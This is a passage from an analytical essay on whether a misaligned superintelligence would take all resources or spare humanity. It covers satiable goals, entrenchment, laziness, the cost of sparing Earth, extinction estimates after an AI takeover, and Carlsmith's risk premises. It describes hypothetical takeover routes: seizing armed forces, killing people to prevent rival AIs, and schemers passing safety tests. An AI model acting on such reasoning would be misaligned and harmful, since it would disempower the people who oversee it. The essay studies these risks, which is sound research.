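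Bostrom's second goal is for the AI to want distant alien AIs to make a "cookie", which could be a one-megabyte file, and to let them influence its behaviour in return. He hopes a few of them would use that influence to help people. In his example, a paperclip maximiser with 10^11 galaxies would trade away 10^9 of them to get cookies from 1% of the alien AIs. If the aliens capture 1% of this, 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1% of the decision power within that group, people would still get a thousand galaxies. By his formula, the AI would actually give up only 10^8 galaxies, which would leave people with a hundred. His conclusion still holds, because he thinks some human values are "highly resource-satiable", and a hundred galaxies would satisfy them as well as a thousand.

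Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give a similar example about human planners. A planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat, and only a tiny bit about animals, might allow factory farming in a poor society but discourage it in a very rich one, because cheaper meat matters less as society gets richer. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that cares slightly about people but values every additional paperclip as much as the first and adds its goals together. It would be no more willing to spare people when it had a galaxy than when it had a factory.

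An AI with an insatiable goal might still leave people enough to live on, if it also cares about them and combines its goals in the right way. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would care enough. They write that leaving us alone would take few of an AI's resources, but that it would still need a reason to give those up. They compare us to chimpanzees, which many people care about but which are endangered because people also want land and wood. The comparison fits a world of many competing AIs better than one AI with many goals, since some of the people cutting down the forests don't care about chimpanzees.

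### Spending on certainty and defence

Even an AI with one simple goal might never fully achieve it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI whose only goal was to paint a particular car red could probably still find ways to use more energy to make extra sure the car was red, and to build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

Goldstein and Robinson call this behaviour "entrenchment" and give three assumptions that lead to it. The AI maximises expected utility. It gives every possible event a probability above zero, so it can't be completely certain that it has succeeded. And it counts meeting or exceeding the goal as full success. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips might make a million and be 99.999% confident of success, but it could still gain something by making or checking more. Asking for exactly a thousand removes the reason to make more, but the AI could keep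 counting them.

However, the AI has very little to gain. Suppose its utility is 1 if the car is red and 0 otherwise. If the AI is 99.999% sure that the car is red, finding and fixing every possible mistake would add only 0.00001 to its expected utility. Seizing the resources to do this might also lead to a fight in which somebody destroys the car. The table assumes that taking over would remove all of the AI's other doubts, so the change in expected utility is the AI's initial doubt minus the risk created by taking over.

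| Doubt that the car is red | Risk that taking over ruins the car | Change in expected utility from taking over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | +0.009 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.00099 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | +0.0000099 |
| 1 in 100,000 | None | +0.00001 |

An AI could also do something easier first, such as looking at the car through a second camera. If that reduced its doubt to one in ten million, a takeover with a one-in-a-million risk of ruining the car would no longer be worthwhile. More computers might not help with some remaining doubts, such as whether the AI's memory is reliable.

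But if the AI cares only about the car, it has no better use for its time or energy, and losing a fight matters to it only if the car is damaged. A gain of 0.00001 is then worth having, even though the most the AI can ever get is 1. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right about an AI that can take over without putting its goal at risk. Their argument often fails for a weaker AI, or for one that has something to lose by seizing resources. A penalty of just 0.001 for seizing them would be a hundred times the gain in certainty.

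Defence is harder to dismiss, because an AI that wants something to last has much more to gain from it. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that somebody repaints the car, it will almost certainly still be red next year, but it has only a 37% chance of staying red for a million years. Perfect defences would therefore raise the AI's chance of success by at most one in a million if it wants a red car for a year, and by about 63 percentage points if it wants one for a million years. Yudkowsky and Soares have the longer period in mind, since they mention defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. So a goal with no end date can give an AI a strong reason to gather resources, even if it needs very little energy at any one time.

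Goldstein and Robinson think goals with a date may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, though an AI that is unsure what time it is might carry on past the deadline. They consider permanent shutdown a safer goal than most because an AI can hardly be wrong in believing that it still exists, whereas it can wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips. An AI that has succeeded in shutting down permanently also can't entrench. Before its first attempt, the AI might try to disempower people in case a failed attempt led them to block later ones. Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying to disempower people would make them more likely to interfere, so the AI would do better just to attempt to shut down.

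### Systems that don't maximise anything

These calculations all assume an AI that takes every opportunity, however small, to increase its expected utility. Grace argues that useful AIs don't have to do this. Perfect utility maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could do, so every real system with goals is at best what she calls a "pseudo-agent". A thermostat is a very weak one. A stronger one might also adjust the windows, and a system close to true maximisation might build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

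She thinks there could be many useful systems towards the thermostat end. Her example is a robot with a huge number of rules that each link a situation to a movement, such as raising its hands when it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. The rules might reliably produce a tidy house, but the robot wouldn't look for new ways to tidy or try to improve itself, because it has no rules for doing so. It might have no use for a second house's worth of resources, even though one could tidy any number of houses.

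Omohundro expected systems with inconsistent preferences to repair themselves until they became maximisers. Grace accepts some pressure in this direction, but questions where it would lead. In her example, an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it has been inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that unhelpful repairs like this are rarer than helpful ones, so the example shows only that self-repair might be slow or end somewhere unexpected.

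She also expects buyers' preferences to matter. Employers, for example, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. If strong maximisers tend to do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy systems that maximise less strongly.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that customers will want harder work done. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, also in the book's online material, they argue that tasks such as developing medical cures require initiative and perseverance, so AI companies will train for both. *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that they use "wanting" only to describe behaviour, namely reliably steering towards certain results and adapting to obstacles. By this definition, a system built entirely from rules could still want things.

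The reply is strong against the example of the house-tidying robot, because nobody would ask such a robot to cure cancer. It is less clear that persevering on one project would lead an AI to take all resources. A researcher can work on a cure for twenty years and get around every obstacle without wanting to take everything. Grace's position depends on AIs being persistent in this limited way. She doesn't show that training would produce such AIs, and she concedes that the most profitable amount of goal-seeking is probably more than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than those who profit.

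### Limits on effort

Developers could also try to limit how hard an AI works. *Laziness in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests having an AI minimise the energy its plans use or the computation it needs to make them. Plans it can work out quickly may also be easier for people to understand. Commenter Garrett Baker supports the general idea but warns that existing methods of this kind, known as quantilization, have problems.

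A quantilizer starts with a list of ordinary actions, each with a probability, and picks at random from, say, the best 1% instead of taking the best. This makes any action at most a hundred times more likely than it was on the list. If a catastrophic action had a probability of one in a million, it now has a probability of at most one in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, however, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 63%. The method also depends on catastrophic actions being rare on the original list.

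Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in *Can we just make it lazy?*, where they argue that "satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium". Very lazy people might create a hard-working mind to do everything for them if they saw an easy way to do it. A satisficing AI might do the same, since it would find the result good enough, or it might make itself less lazy if that took little effort.

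An AI that doesn't mind building a hard-working servant need not build one, because its choice depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. But to stay safe, it would have to avoid building one on every task it ever did, since a single servant could be enough to cause a disaster. If the servant's energy use counted as the AI's own, the AI would save no energy by delegating, but developers would need a clear rule about whose energy counts.

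Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI designing another AI has much the same problem as human designers, because the new system might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an unwanted way. A shutdown-seeking AI would therefore prefer to build something safe, perhaps another shutdown-seeker. A satisficer has less reason to be careful if it has already met its standard and doesn't care what the AI it built does next.

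In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the lazy-person comparison and the argument about adding up preferences are both simplifications. Their underlying reason for doubting that laziness would be robust is that pushing the world in one direction is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than pushing it only a little and never building anything that would push harder. They expect training for laziness to produce a superficial change that wouldn't last as the AI became capable enough to cure cancer. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which designs training finds and has little to do with how many goals an AI has. If they are right, even 20 goals that all looked satiable in the laboratory might not stay that way.

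### Why a satisfied AI could still be dangerous

An AI that wanted only a few solar systems' worth of resources would need little by the standards of the galaxy, but it would start on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares think the simplest way for it to reach other solar systems would be to use up Earth's resources and make the planet uninhabitable. It could get what it wanted without killing anyone, but it might not bother if it didn't care about people. It might also see people as competitors, or as a threat because they could build a rival superintelligence.

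Even an AI that wants only to shut down could be dangerous if it had an odd idea of what shutting down involves. Goldstein and Robinson mention one that blows itself up along with a large part of the population, and one that believes it is identical to all of its copies and destroys the world so that none of them survives. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off.

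Giving an AI what it wants would also protect people only up to a point. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* warns that if 90% of an AI's motivation came from easily satisfied goals and 10% from ambitious ones, satisfying the easy goals could leave the ambitious ones driving its behavior. The paper also expects that once AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity, even those with easily satisfied goals would still be at high risk of taking control. An AI that trusted its developers to keep giving it perfect scores might still take control because it trusted itself more.

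Such an AI might need only one computer and a small power station. To make sure nobody interfered with them, it could take over the world's armed forces and permanently prevent people from building anything that might threaten it. It would leave nearly all the resources within its reach untouched, and people might live comfortably for millions of years, but they would never regain control.

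## AI systems that take over but leave Earth usable

An AI with an insatiable goal could take nearly everything within reach and still leave people Earth and enough sunlight to live on. Humanity would survive, but the outcome would still be catastrophic because people would never regain control of their future. Its probability depends on how much the AI would have to give up to spare Earth and whether it would have any reason to do so.

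### Earth's share of the sunlight

A common argument for optimism is that the Solar System is so big that a superintelligence could easily do without Earth. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answered by working out what Earth's sunlight would cost. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that catches all its light. To keep Earth sunlit, the AI would have to leave a gap. Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so the share of sunlight that reaches it is:

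π × (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4π × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

By leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, the AI would lose less than half a billionth of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault won't give you the money, even though it is the same share of his wealth.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would need a reason to leave a gap, even if doing so took very little energy. An AI that leaves a gap has slightly less energy for everything else it wants, so it will leave one only if it wants something the gap provides. Giving at random wouldn't help either, because Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and far more than 2.2 billion things cost that much.

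This refutes the claim that the size of the Solar System alone protects us, but the comparison is less helpful as a guide to what an AI would do. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. He can't give $77 to everyone because that would cost about $600 billion, but an AI would have only one Earth to spare. One commenter thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Another replied that Earth might not be the only candidate, since a superintelligence could see humanity as one of its many predecessors, along with every earlier AI model.

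Yudkowsky accepts that the outcome depends entirely on what the AI wants, but adds that an AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large Solar System to keep them alive. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output, not counting the energy lost in producing food.

### Paying for the sunlight

People might hope to buy the sunlight from the AI. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25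 hours and Sylvania works 45.

But Ricardo's law compares trading with leaving each other alone. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, but it would do better to seize Sylvania's land if that saved two hours and nothing stopped it. Likewise, trade didn't protect most horses after cars arrived. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be in Freedonia's position, because it could probably use Earth's sunlight to make more of what it values than people could.

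This argument is convincing for an AI that can do everything people do at lower cost, but it applies less to an AI that still depends on people.

### Why an indifferent AI would not go elsewhere

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives several reasons why an AI that cared nothing for people would kill them. One is that it could use the energy in living things, as well as the Sun's, to start expanding into space sooner. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an earlier start would let the AI reach more of them.

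The AI could also kill everyone without touching a single living thing. If it enclosed the Sun or took it apart, Earth would freeze.

Soares's other main reason is that people might build a rival superintelligence. The AI could watch everyone closely enough to prevent this, but Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart for materials.

How much this last reason matters depends on the AI's power. In the comments on Soares's post, Shulman argues that an advanced AI society could provide several superintelligent police for every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems right for an AI with the resources of a star. But for an AI that had only just gained an advantage over humans and had few machines, killing people might take fewer resources and be more reliable than policing them.

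### What it would cost to spare people

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, objects that Soares leaves out the numbers. He estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He thinks rapid industrial growth is more likely than a Dyson sphere to make Earth uninhabitable. He guesses that keeping the planet liveable would delay the AI's growth by closer to a month than a year.

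Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Either delay would reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

For an AI that plans to spread beyond the Solar System, the delay matters far more than the sunlight. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025) cites an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, losing a billionth of them would mean losing four galaxies, or 400 billion stars. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

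An AI that cares slightly about people might still not leave Earth intact, because saving only the people would delay it less. Greenblatt suggests that it might expand at full speed until it could easily build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume expanding, even if this boiled the oceans. It might also scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, known as uploads, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

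### A threshold for sparing Earth

We can express Christiano's argument as a simple rule. Suppose an AI's utility is the share of its resources that it uses for its other goals, plus a bonus of w if people survive on Earth. If the AI must give up a share c of its resources to spare Earth, it will do so when w is greater than c.

- If the AI takes Earth, its utility is 1.
- If it spares Earth, its utility is 1 − c + w.

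The AI therefore spares Earth if w is greater than c. If sparing Earth means giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of the AI's resources, a weight of one billionth is enough.

We don't know what weight, w, a real AI would put on human survival. If w were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the AI would almost certainly spare Earth, since the chance that w is below the threshold would be 4.5 × 10^-10. If the logarithm of w were uniformly distributed instead, with w between 10^-20 and 1, about 9.35 of the 20 factors of ten in that range would be above the threshold, so the chance that the AI spares Earth would be about 47%.

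The table shows how the result changes with how much the AI gives up by sparing people, the lower limit on w, and the chance that w is exactly zero.

| Share of resources that sparing people costs | w between 10^-20 and 1 | w between 10^-30 and 1 | w between 10^-20 and 1, but zero for half of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| 4.5 × 10^-10 (Earth's sunlight) | 47% | 31% | 23% |
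| One trillionth | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 × 10^-15 (energy for human bodies) | 73% | 49% | 37% |

All these figures are illustrations, and nobody has evidence that the weight would follow either distribution. The choice between a uniform and a logarithmic scale largely determines the answer, as it does for the share of resources an AI uses. On the logarithmic scale, reducing what the AI must give up to spare people by a factor of 450, from the sunlight that reaches Earth to a trillionth of the Sun's output, raises the chance that it spares them only from 47% to 60%.

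Both distributions give a probability of zero to w being exactly zero, so that case needs separate treatment. An AI with no concern for people (w = 0) takes Earth even if sparing it would mean giving up very little. If 90% of AIs were like this, the 47% would fall to about 5%. Yudkowsky's and Soares's arguments are about this kind of AI, so Christiano can accept them and still disagree about how common such AIs would be.

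An AI could also place negative weight on human survival. Christiano points out that when sparing people would take so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more than those resources. An AI that slightly disliked people might kill them even if it gained nothing by doing so.

### Slight concern and a slight share

Even an AI that cares slightly about people may not leave them a small share of resources. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter objects that Greenblatt moves too easily from "slight caring" to "a slight share of resources". Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches unless they want variety.

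Suppose the AI values human survival as much as having one more star. It would then leave a gap in a Dyson sphere for Earth, because it would lose less than a billionth of a star by doing so. But it would let people die if sparing Earth delayed its expansion and meant losing four galaxies. One star is only about 2.5 × 10^-21 of the stars in 4 billion galaxies, so that is the weight the AI would be giving to human survival.

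Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of concern that leads an AI to give up a billionth of its resources even after it learns how vast they are. He thinks this is fairly natural, because even people with broadly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. That describes people reasonably well, but an AI trained to maximize something might value a galaxy at exactly a hundred billion times as much as a star. The commenter thinks this is more likely for systems trained by reinforcement learning.

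An impatient AI could also lose much more than a billionth by waiting. If its concern for the future halved every three years, it would lose about 1.9% of everything it hoped to gain by waiting one month. Even if its concern took 58,000 years to halve, it would still lose about a millionth. Greenblatt points out that impatience would also make an AI more willing to make deals with people and less interested in taking over, since much of the benefit would come too late.

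Competition between AIs could make an AI lose even more by protecting people. Suppose two AIs each control half of all industry and double what they control every month. If one of them stops for a month to protect people, its share falls to a third of the total, which is a third less than it would have had. Without competition, it would lose less than a billionth. The two AIs could avoid this by both agreeing to stop, and Greenblatt considers competition a serious problem mainly if they can't coordinate. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

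### Whether slight concern is easier to instil

Soares and Yudkowsky have a more basic objection to Christiano's argument. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, from 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care only a very tiny amount to spare us. But he compares this to a computer that runs the old operating system DOS most of the time and Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, where somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11.

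Reducing how much an AI cares doesn't make it easier to specify what it should care about. An AI that cared slightly about smiling faces might fill a small moon with pictures of them and let the people die. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he doesn't count as survival. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post adds that whatever makes an AI care slightly about people must not also make it care a lot about a distorted version of them.

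Nobody designed people to care about other species, yet many do. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. The evidence is mixed, because people have also driven many species to extinction. Humans are also a single example, as one of Greenblatt's critics says, and minds that developed in other ways may have other desires. Still, people's concern for other species is hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI can care even slightly about humans only if somebody solves the whole alignment problem.

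An AI trained on human writing may also develop this kind of concern more easily than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. As Carlsmith argued about goals in general, a capable AI will already have a detailed concept of what people want, so training only has to make that concept motivate it. In terms of the comparison, Windows 11 would already be on the computer. We still don't know whether training would ever make the AI care about what people want.

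Sparing people also requires less than full alignment. A fully aligned AI would have to get the details of a good future right and never let another goal outweigh them. An AI that spares people would only need to let them go on living more or less as they choose. That goal is still fairly specific, but much less so than creating the best possible future.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about messy goals also supports Christiano's view, because an AI with more goals is more likely to have at least one that protects people. If an AI had 1,000 independent goals, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of protecting people, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, it would be only 0.1%. But having more goals also makes it more likely that at least one is bad for people, such as a goal of remaking them.

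Soares and Yudkowsky may be right about how hard it would be to deliberately give an AI slight concern for humans, but they haven't shown that it couldn't arise by accident. A reader of Greenblatt's post asked why developers couldn't amplify slight concern if it is so easy to get. Developers would first have to find it among the AI's other motives and then make it outweigh all of them. An AI that gave this concern a weight of one millionth would give up a billionth of its resources to spare Earth, but it would still have almost every reason to take over.

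### Payment from others

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if it expected a reward from someone else, such as aliens who would trade for living humans. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that other AIs would be less willing to trust an AI that had killed its creators. Another replies that those AIs might think people no more capable of negotiating than rocks, and so not hold the killing against it.

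Some proponents extend the idea to beings that the AI can never contact. Christiano suggests that people who had kept control of their own AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, then give resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that had just taken over might be unsure whether it was in one of these simulations. Suppose the reward were worth a thousandth of everything the AI hoped to gain, and sparing people meant giving up a billionth. Sparing them would be worthwhile as long as the AI thought the chance of receiving the reward was above one in a million.

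The same calculation could lead the AI to kill or freeze people if it expected a larger reward for that. A critic of Greenblatt's post suggests that some buyers might prefer a perfectly preserved copy of humanity to people who had lived for millions of years in poor conditions. Stored brain scans would also be easier to sell to many buyers. Greenblatt finds it surprising that the highest bidder would want something people consider as bad as death. Soares thinks a sale to aliens is plausible, but doubts that people who ask why an AI wouldn't leave us alone have an alien zoo in mind.

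This argument works only if someone who cares about people has enough resources to compensate the AI for sparing them, and if the AI takes that possibility seriously before people die. We have no observations about the first condition. The second is doubtful if the AI is in a hurry or has to kill people to take over.

### Estimates of extinction after a takeover

Greenblatt's notes contain some of the most detailed estimates. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, he puts the probability of human extinction within 300 years at about 25% and expects about half of the people then alive to die. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

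He considers three ways people could die. Industrial growth could make Earth uninhabitable, the AI could want people dead or drastically changed, or killing them could help it gain or keep power.

| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Kills about 25% of people on average | 5% |

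The figures for the takeover assume that industrial growth hasn't already caused extinction. Together, the three causes give a roughly 25% chance of extinction. Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die in the remaining 75% of cases, which adds another 26 percentage points to the expected share of deaths.

Most of the disagreement is about industrial growth. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from trade, and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. That leaves a 68% chance that the AI would spare people from industrial growth because of a small motive. He then makes smaller adjustments, mainly because an AI might care a lot about keeping people alive.

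A reader of Redwood Research's notes accepts this way of reasoning but puts the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10–15%. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12%, the chance that a small motive saves people falls from 68% to about 10%. Nearly all of the change in the final estimate would come from this probability, which neither of them can measure.

In the later discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive, without trade, at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give it enough reason at about 75%, if the AI cares about trade with beings it can't contact and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If both figures applied to every AI and the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%, close to his original 85%. If only half of all AIs cared about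 such trade, the chance would be about 59%. Greenblatt accepts that the motives aren't fully independent, because people's unwillingness to pay to rescue other people would weaken the case for trade and also be evidence that AIs wouldn't care.

He also became somewhat more pessimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of all people, or does something just as bad to them, to about 35%. He kept his estimate for something like extinction at about 25%. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he had given a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which implies about a 33% chance of extinction. In the same discussion, Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that billions of people would die.

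These estimates also depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI uploads them without their consent, unless they would accept it after thinking it over. In the same future, someone who doesn't believe an upload could be the same person would count many more deaths, while someone interested only in whether humanity's descendants exist might count fewer.

### Permanent disempowerment without extinction

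If Greenblatt's figures are roughly right, the most likely result of an AI takeover is that some people survive but are not in control. Nesov also considers this a likely future if AI development continues on its present course. In his scenario, superintelligent AIs keep nearly all the galaxies and leave people a tiny share, but use that share so efficiently that people can live very well. People would lose the chance to grow into anything comparable to the AIs, and in the very distant future their small store of resources would run out sooner than a larger one would.

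Nesov considers the worry that AIs would treat us as we treat animals. He notes that the species people endanger usually take a lot of resources to preserve, while farm animals suffer because people get something useful from them. A mature superintelligence would need few resources to preserve people and would have no practical use for them, so it would have little reason to remove or exploit them. Nesov accepts that this argument requires the AI to have at least a slight preference for keeping people alive. He thinks training on human writing might give it one, similar to our own probable reluctance to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources.

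One commenter calls this balance very fragile, because AIs that valued people a little less would let them die, and AIs that valued them a little more would share real power. In the threshold example, however, the range between these results is wide. Suppose an AI spares Earth if its weight on people is above 4.5 × 10^-10, and shares power only if the weight is above one thousandth. If the weight is log-uniformly distributed between 10^-20 and 1, people die in 53% of cases, survive without power in 32%, and share power in 15%. The threshold for sharing power and the distribution are both arbitrary, but in this example an AI could value people over a million times more than the minimum needed to spare Earth and still give them no say.

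A weight in that range would protect people only after the AIs were firmly in control. During the takeover, killing people might raise an AI's chance of success by 1%, which would outweigh a much smaller concern for their survival. Greenblatt therefore expects very small motives to do little to prevent deaths at this stage. Nesov also sees the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage as the main remaining danger, and thinks it might last longer than people usually expect.

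## Turning counts into probability estimates

Greenblatt's estimates of extinction apply only if AIs have already taken over. To estimate how likely a takeover is, we have to return to the AI's goal and ask how much we can learn from counting possible goals, given that developers trained the AI, tested it and decided to use it.

### Updating the odds

Call a goal acceptable if it is close enough to what the developers intended that people would be content for a powerful AI to pursue it. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds that an AI's goal is acceptable:

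odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the goal is acceptable) / P(evidence if it is not)

Suppose a count gives acceptable goals prior odds of one to a million. If what we learn about training is 2^20 (1,048,576) times as probable when the goal is acceptable as when it is not, we multiply the prior odds by that factor, and the posterior odds are about even.

| Evidence favours acceptable goals by a factor of | New odds | Probability of an acceptable goal |
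|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 2^10 | 1 to 977 | 0.1% |
| 2^20 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| 2^30 | 1,074 to 1 | 99.9% |

Passing a test doubles the odds that an AI has an acceptable goal if every AI with such a goal passes and half of the others fail. Twenty such passes would bring the odds to about even, provided the results are independent. But if AIs with unacceptable goals usually recognise a test, as a schemer would, and pass 99% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.01, and it would take about 1,375 passes to make them even. If those AIs always pass, testing doesn't change the odds.

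The starting odds also depend on how far we trust the count. Suppose we are 90% confident in a measure that makes acceptable goals one in a million, and give the other 10% to a measure that makes them one in ten. Our prior is then about 1%, ten thousand times higher than the first measure alone would give, and doubling the odds seven times would make an acceptable goal more likely than not. Few people could defend even 90% confidence in one measure over goals, given how much the choice of measure changed the answer for a circle's chords. So a count can justify a low starting probability, but hardly ever an astronomically low one.

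### Which way training pushes

Training could also make acceptable goals less likely. If it favoured the other goals by a factor of a thousand, odds of one to a million would become one to a billion. We therefore need to know both what training selects for and how strongly.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, argue that developers would select against AIs that leave Earth without hurting anyone. If a laboratory built a very intelligent AI that left immediately, the laboratory would have nothing to use or sell, so its researchers would go back to work until they had an AI they could exploit. They also expect companies to train AI workers to promote their employer's success, which often comes at another company's expense.

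This is a good reason to expect that few AIs will ignore us completely, but a weaker reason to expect AIs that take everything. Customers pay for the computing an AI uses, so developers also have some reason to favour systems that finish a task cheaply and then stop.

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gave a 70% chance that enough ordinary training of this kind would prevent catastrophic misalignment. He pointed out that existing models are friendly. The MIRI researcher Max Harms replied that such training teaches an AI to say what its raters want to hear. He wrote that an AI rated by slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery.

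An AI that wants to please its raters will get high ratings at least as reliably as one that wants what is good for them. By Bayes' rule, high ratings can therefore be strong evidence against the hypothesis that an AI wants paperclips and doesn't understand people, but they don't help distinguish the first two kinds of AI. Bentham's Bulldog conceded to Harms that existing models were not so much nice as lacking in agency, so their friendliness is also poor evidence about an AI that makes and carries out its own plans.

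### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the risk without counting goals. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. He calls such a system misaligned, for practical purposes, if it would seek power in unintended ways in the situations it will actually meet.

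| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
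| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, or a percentage point or two higher if we include catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Much of his argument concerns people and institutions. He puts the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to disempowerment at only 40%, because that damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and disempowerment is far worse. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might ban some systems. An AI could also have difficulty hiding a factory or a large computing centre. But if AI systems improve very quickly, people will have less time to learn from early failures, and cautious developers may lose ground to reckless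 ones.

A count of goals could affect this estimate mainly through the premise about how hard alignment is. Even if a count made us certain of that premise, the estimate would rise only to about 13% if the other figures stayed the same. Those figures would probably change too, because if alignment is that hard, failures are also more common and harder to correct.

Small changes in the probabilities change the total a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points brings the total to 12%, and lowering each by ten points brings it to 1.8%. In Carlsmith's tests, low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

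### Where AIs that leave resources alone drop out

Carlsmith's premises are about power and don't specify how much matter or energy an AI uses. An AI with modest goals could fail to satisfy any of several premises. If AIs that care only about their present task are easy to build, the premise about alignment is false. If developers use misaligned systems whose goals have short deadlines, those systems may never cause a trillion dollars of damage. An AI might also cause that much damage but stop once it has what it wants, well short of what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

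But an AI that doesn't take all resources could also satisfy every premise, as would the one that takes over the world's armed forces just to protect its own computer and power station. And an AI that stays under human control isn't covered by Carlsmith's argument, even if people tell it to use every star it can reach. The probability that an AI takes all resources could therefore be higher or lower than his 5%.

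### Whether multiplying stages gives too low an answer

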